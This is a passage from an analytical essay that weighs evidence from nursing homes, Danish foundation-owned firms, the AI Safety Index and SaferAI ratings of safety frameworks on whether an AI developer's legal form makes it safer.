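*Quality of care in for-profit and not-for-profit nursing homes* (Comondore et al., 2009) reviewed 82 studies. In 40 of them, every statistically significant difference favored the nonprofit homes. In three, every such difference favored the for-profit homes, and the rest had mixed results. In the pooled results, nonprofit homes had about 11% more or better-qualified staff, and their residents had about 9% lower odds of pressure sores. Nonprofit homes also used physical restraints less and had fewer violations found by inspectors, but these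 differences could have been due to chance.

The results match what the theory predicts, but ownership was not randomly assigned, and nonprofits may attract healthier residents or managers who care more about quality. The results are also averages, and many for-profit homes provide better care than many nonprofit ones.

This part of the argument applies reasonably well to an AI developer's customers. A hospital can tell whether a model answers questions well, but not whether its developer skipped a test for a rare and dangerous fault.

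Nursing homes and AI developers are financed differently. A nursing home can pay its staff from residents' fees and borrow against its building. An AI developer spends billions of dollars on chips before it knows how well a model will sell. Neither OpenAI's business nor Anthropic has a non-distribution constraint, so their staff and investors can gain from a faster launch. The nursing home evidence therefore supports a structure that the leading AI developers have given up or never had.

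### Danish foundation-owned companies

Foundations control some large commercial businesses in Denmark. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen et al., 2018) compared foundation-owned Danish companies with others and found that foundations kept their companies longer than other owners did. The foundation-owned companies also replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and were more likely to survive.

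These findings suggest that a company can survive without profit-seeking owners in control. They also make it plausible that a foundation could support an AI developer through a costly delay. However, founders usually wait until a company has succeeded before giving it to a foundation, which could explain part of the difference in survival. Low turnover among managers can also mean that a foundation is slow to remove bad ones.

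A company can also be patient without showing restraint. The study measured how long companies lasted and how they financed themselves, not whether they held back profitable products that might harm the public. A Danish foundation's aims rarely require its company to earn less, as the comparison with the Novo Nordisk Foundation showed.

A foundation's ownership would also shrink quickly at an AI developer. Suppose a foundation owns all of a company worth $1 billion, which then sells $20 billion of new shares at that valuation. The foundation would now own less than 5%. It could keep control only through special voting rights, as OpenAI's nonprofit does. Most of the financial gain from a risky launch would go to other shareholders. Many Danish foundations avoid this problem because their companies can fund their growth from profits.

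### AI developers on the AI Safety Index

The most direct comparison is between AI developers that are benefit corporations and those that are conventional companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts reviewed public evidence and survey answers from five of the companies. Each expert graded the companies in the areas he or she knew best. An A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0.

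The table covers the four highest-scoring companies and xAI, which gave up benefit corporation status in 2024. Its last column shows the average of the five grades other than governance. Converting the published letter grades into numbers for this average loses some precision.

| Developer | Legal form | Overall score | Governance grade | Average without governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | PBC | 2.66 | B | 2.46 |
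| OpenAI | PBC controlled by a nonprofit | 2.28 | C | 2.12 |
| Google DeepMind | Part of a conventional company | 2.01 | C- | 2.00 |
| Meta | Conventional company | 1.32 | D+ | 1.00 |
| xAI | Conventional company | 0.65 | F | 0.54 |

The two PBCs came first and second in the index, but part of their score comes from being PBCs. One of the four governance indicators, "Company Structure & Mandate", covers whether a company's legal setup includes enforceable commitments to put safety ahead of profit, so using the index to prove that such a setup makes a company safer would be partly circular.

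The circularity has a limited effect on the overall score. If the reviewers weighted the four governance indicators equally, moving from an F to an A on structure would add 1 point to the governance grade and about 0.17 to the overall score. Structure alone could not explain Anthropic's 0.65 lead over Google DeepMind. But the reviewers chose their own weights, and if they counted structure as half of the governance grade, it could add up to 0.33 to the overall score, which is more than OpenAI's 0.27 lead over Google DeepMind. Without governance, the order stays the same, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind are almost level.

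Companies with the same legal form also differ widely. Google DeepMind leads Meta by 0.69, slightly more than Anthropic's lead over Google DeepMind. If legal form were the main influence on safety, the two conventional companies should have closer scores. OpenAI's nonprofit can block a release, which Anthropic's trust cannot, yet OpenAI scored lower even on governance. That may be because the other three governance indicators concern the treatment of whistleblowers.

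The evidence on structure was uneven, at least in the previous edition. For its Winter 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute gave reviewers several paragraphs on OpenAI and a detailed account of Anthropic's trust, but described Google DeepMind and Meta only as for-profit companies. It didn't mention that Mark Zuckerberg controls the votes at Meta, so he could delay a model without fear of investors replacing him, much as Anthropic's founders can.

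The index also favors companies that disclose a lot and gives credit for answering the institute's own survey. The institute could not check most of what the companies told it. It stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, so the grades do not reflect OpenAI's July security incident or those Anthropic disclosed soon afterward.

According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped commitments to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. This finding is more useful than the ranking because the promise would have been expensive to keep. The same four companies have gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses of their models. All four made both changes, although only two are PBCs.

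The safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit can stop a release, but the institute found it unclear whether anyone at Google DeepMind could do so without the agreement of senior executives. A company with this power in its structure can still get a mediocre grade for its safety work.

### Ratings of written safety policies

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated 12 companies' policies for managing catastrophic risks. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, used 65 criteria based partly on practice in aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

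Anthropic did especially well on one criterion that matters to its structure, scoring 75% for having a senior executive responsible for risk, while the median company scored zero. An ordinary corporation could appoint such an executive without changing its charter. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company adopting the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54% overall, so even Anthropic was far behind what other developers had collectively shown to be possible.

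All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many policies say that a company "may consider" a step such as pausing development, which makes it hard to prove later that the company broke its word. The study rated only the companies' written policies. In February 2026, after the study came out, Anthropic removed its promise to pause.

Anthropic ranks first in both rankings, but this is weaker confirmation than two independent rankings would provide. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators to grade safety policies and drew on the evidence SaferAI had collected. Its reviewers did their own scoring, but both groups looked for similar things in similar documents.

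### Why legal form is hard to isolate

Founders choose their company's legal form, and those who worry most about safety are more likely to choose an unusual one. If Anthropic's founders had formed an ordinary corporation, they would probably still have hired safety researchers and published detailed policies. A comparison between Anthropic and Meta therefore mixes the effect of legal form with the effect of the founders' beliefs. Researchers call this a selection problem, and it affects nearly every comparison above.

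Chen and Mezzanotti's results suggest that investors who care about social benefits seek out public benefit corporations (PBCs), so a PBC may have more sympathetic owners as well as a different charter. Staff may sort themselves in the same way, since a researcher who wants to work on safety is more likely to apply to a company known for it.

There are also too few developers for statistics to help much. Two of the top four on the index are PBCs. If legal form made no difference and the order were random, those two would still take the first two places one time in six. Including all nine developers lowers the chance to one in 36, but the five added include three Chinese companies that work under different laws and the French company Mistral, so the companies in the larger group also differ in more ways unrelated to legal form.

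Even the leading American developers have different commercial positions. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, so they could delay an AI model more easily than a company that sells little else. Anthropic depends on business customers, who may demand more careful testing than people using a free chatbot. California's rules on safety policies apply to large developers whatever their charters say, which should make those policies more alike.

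Following one company over time avoids some of these problems, but grades can change for many reasons besides legal form. xAI, Meta and OpenAI all kept the same legal form between the Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 editions, but xAI fell from fourth place to seventh, Meta rose from sixth to fourth, and OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C.

Chen and Mezzanotti came closest to solving the selection problem by using the state restrictions on pension funds, which changed the number of startups that became PBCs for reasons unrelated to any one founder. Researchers could use the same restrictions to compare how startups treat customers or report accidents. This method would work for thousands of small companies, but not for a handful of frontier AI developers, most of them in California.

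Individual decisions are better evidence about those developers than grades are. For example, when OpenAI's safety committee formally asked for delays, it used a power that an ordinary corporation does not have to give anyone.
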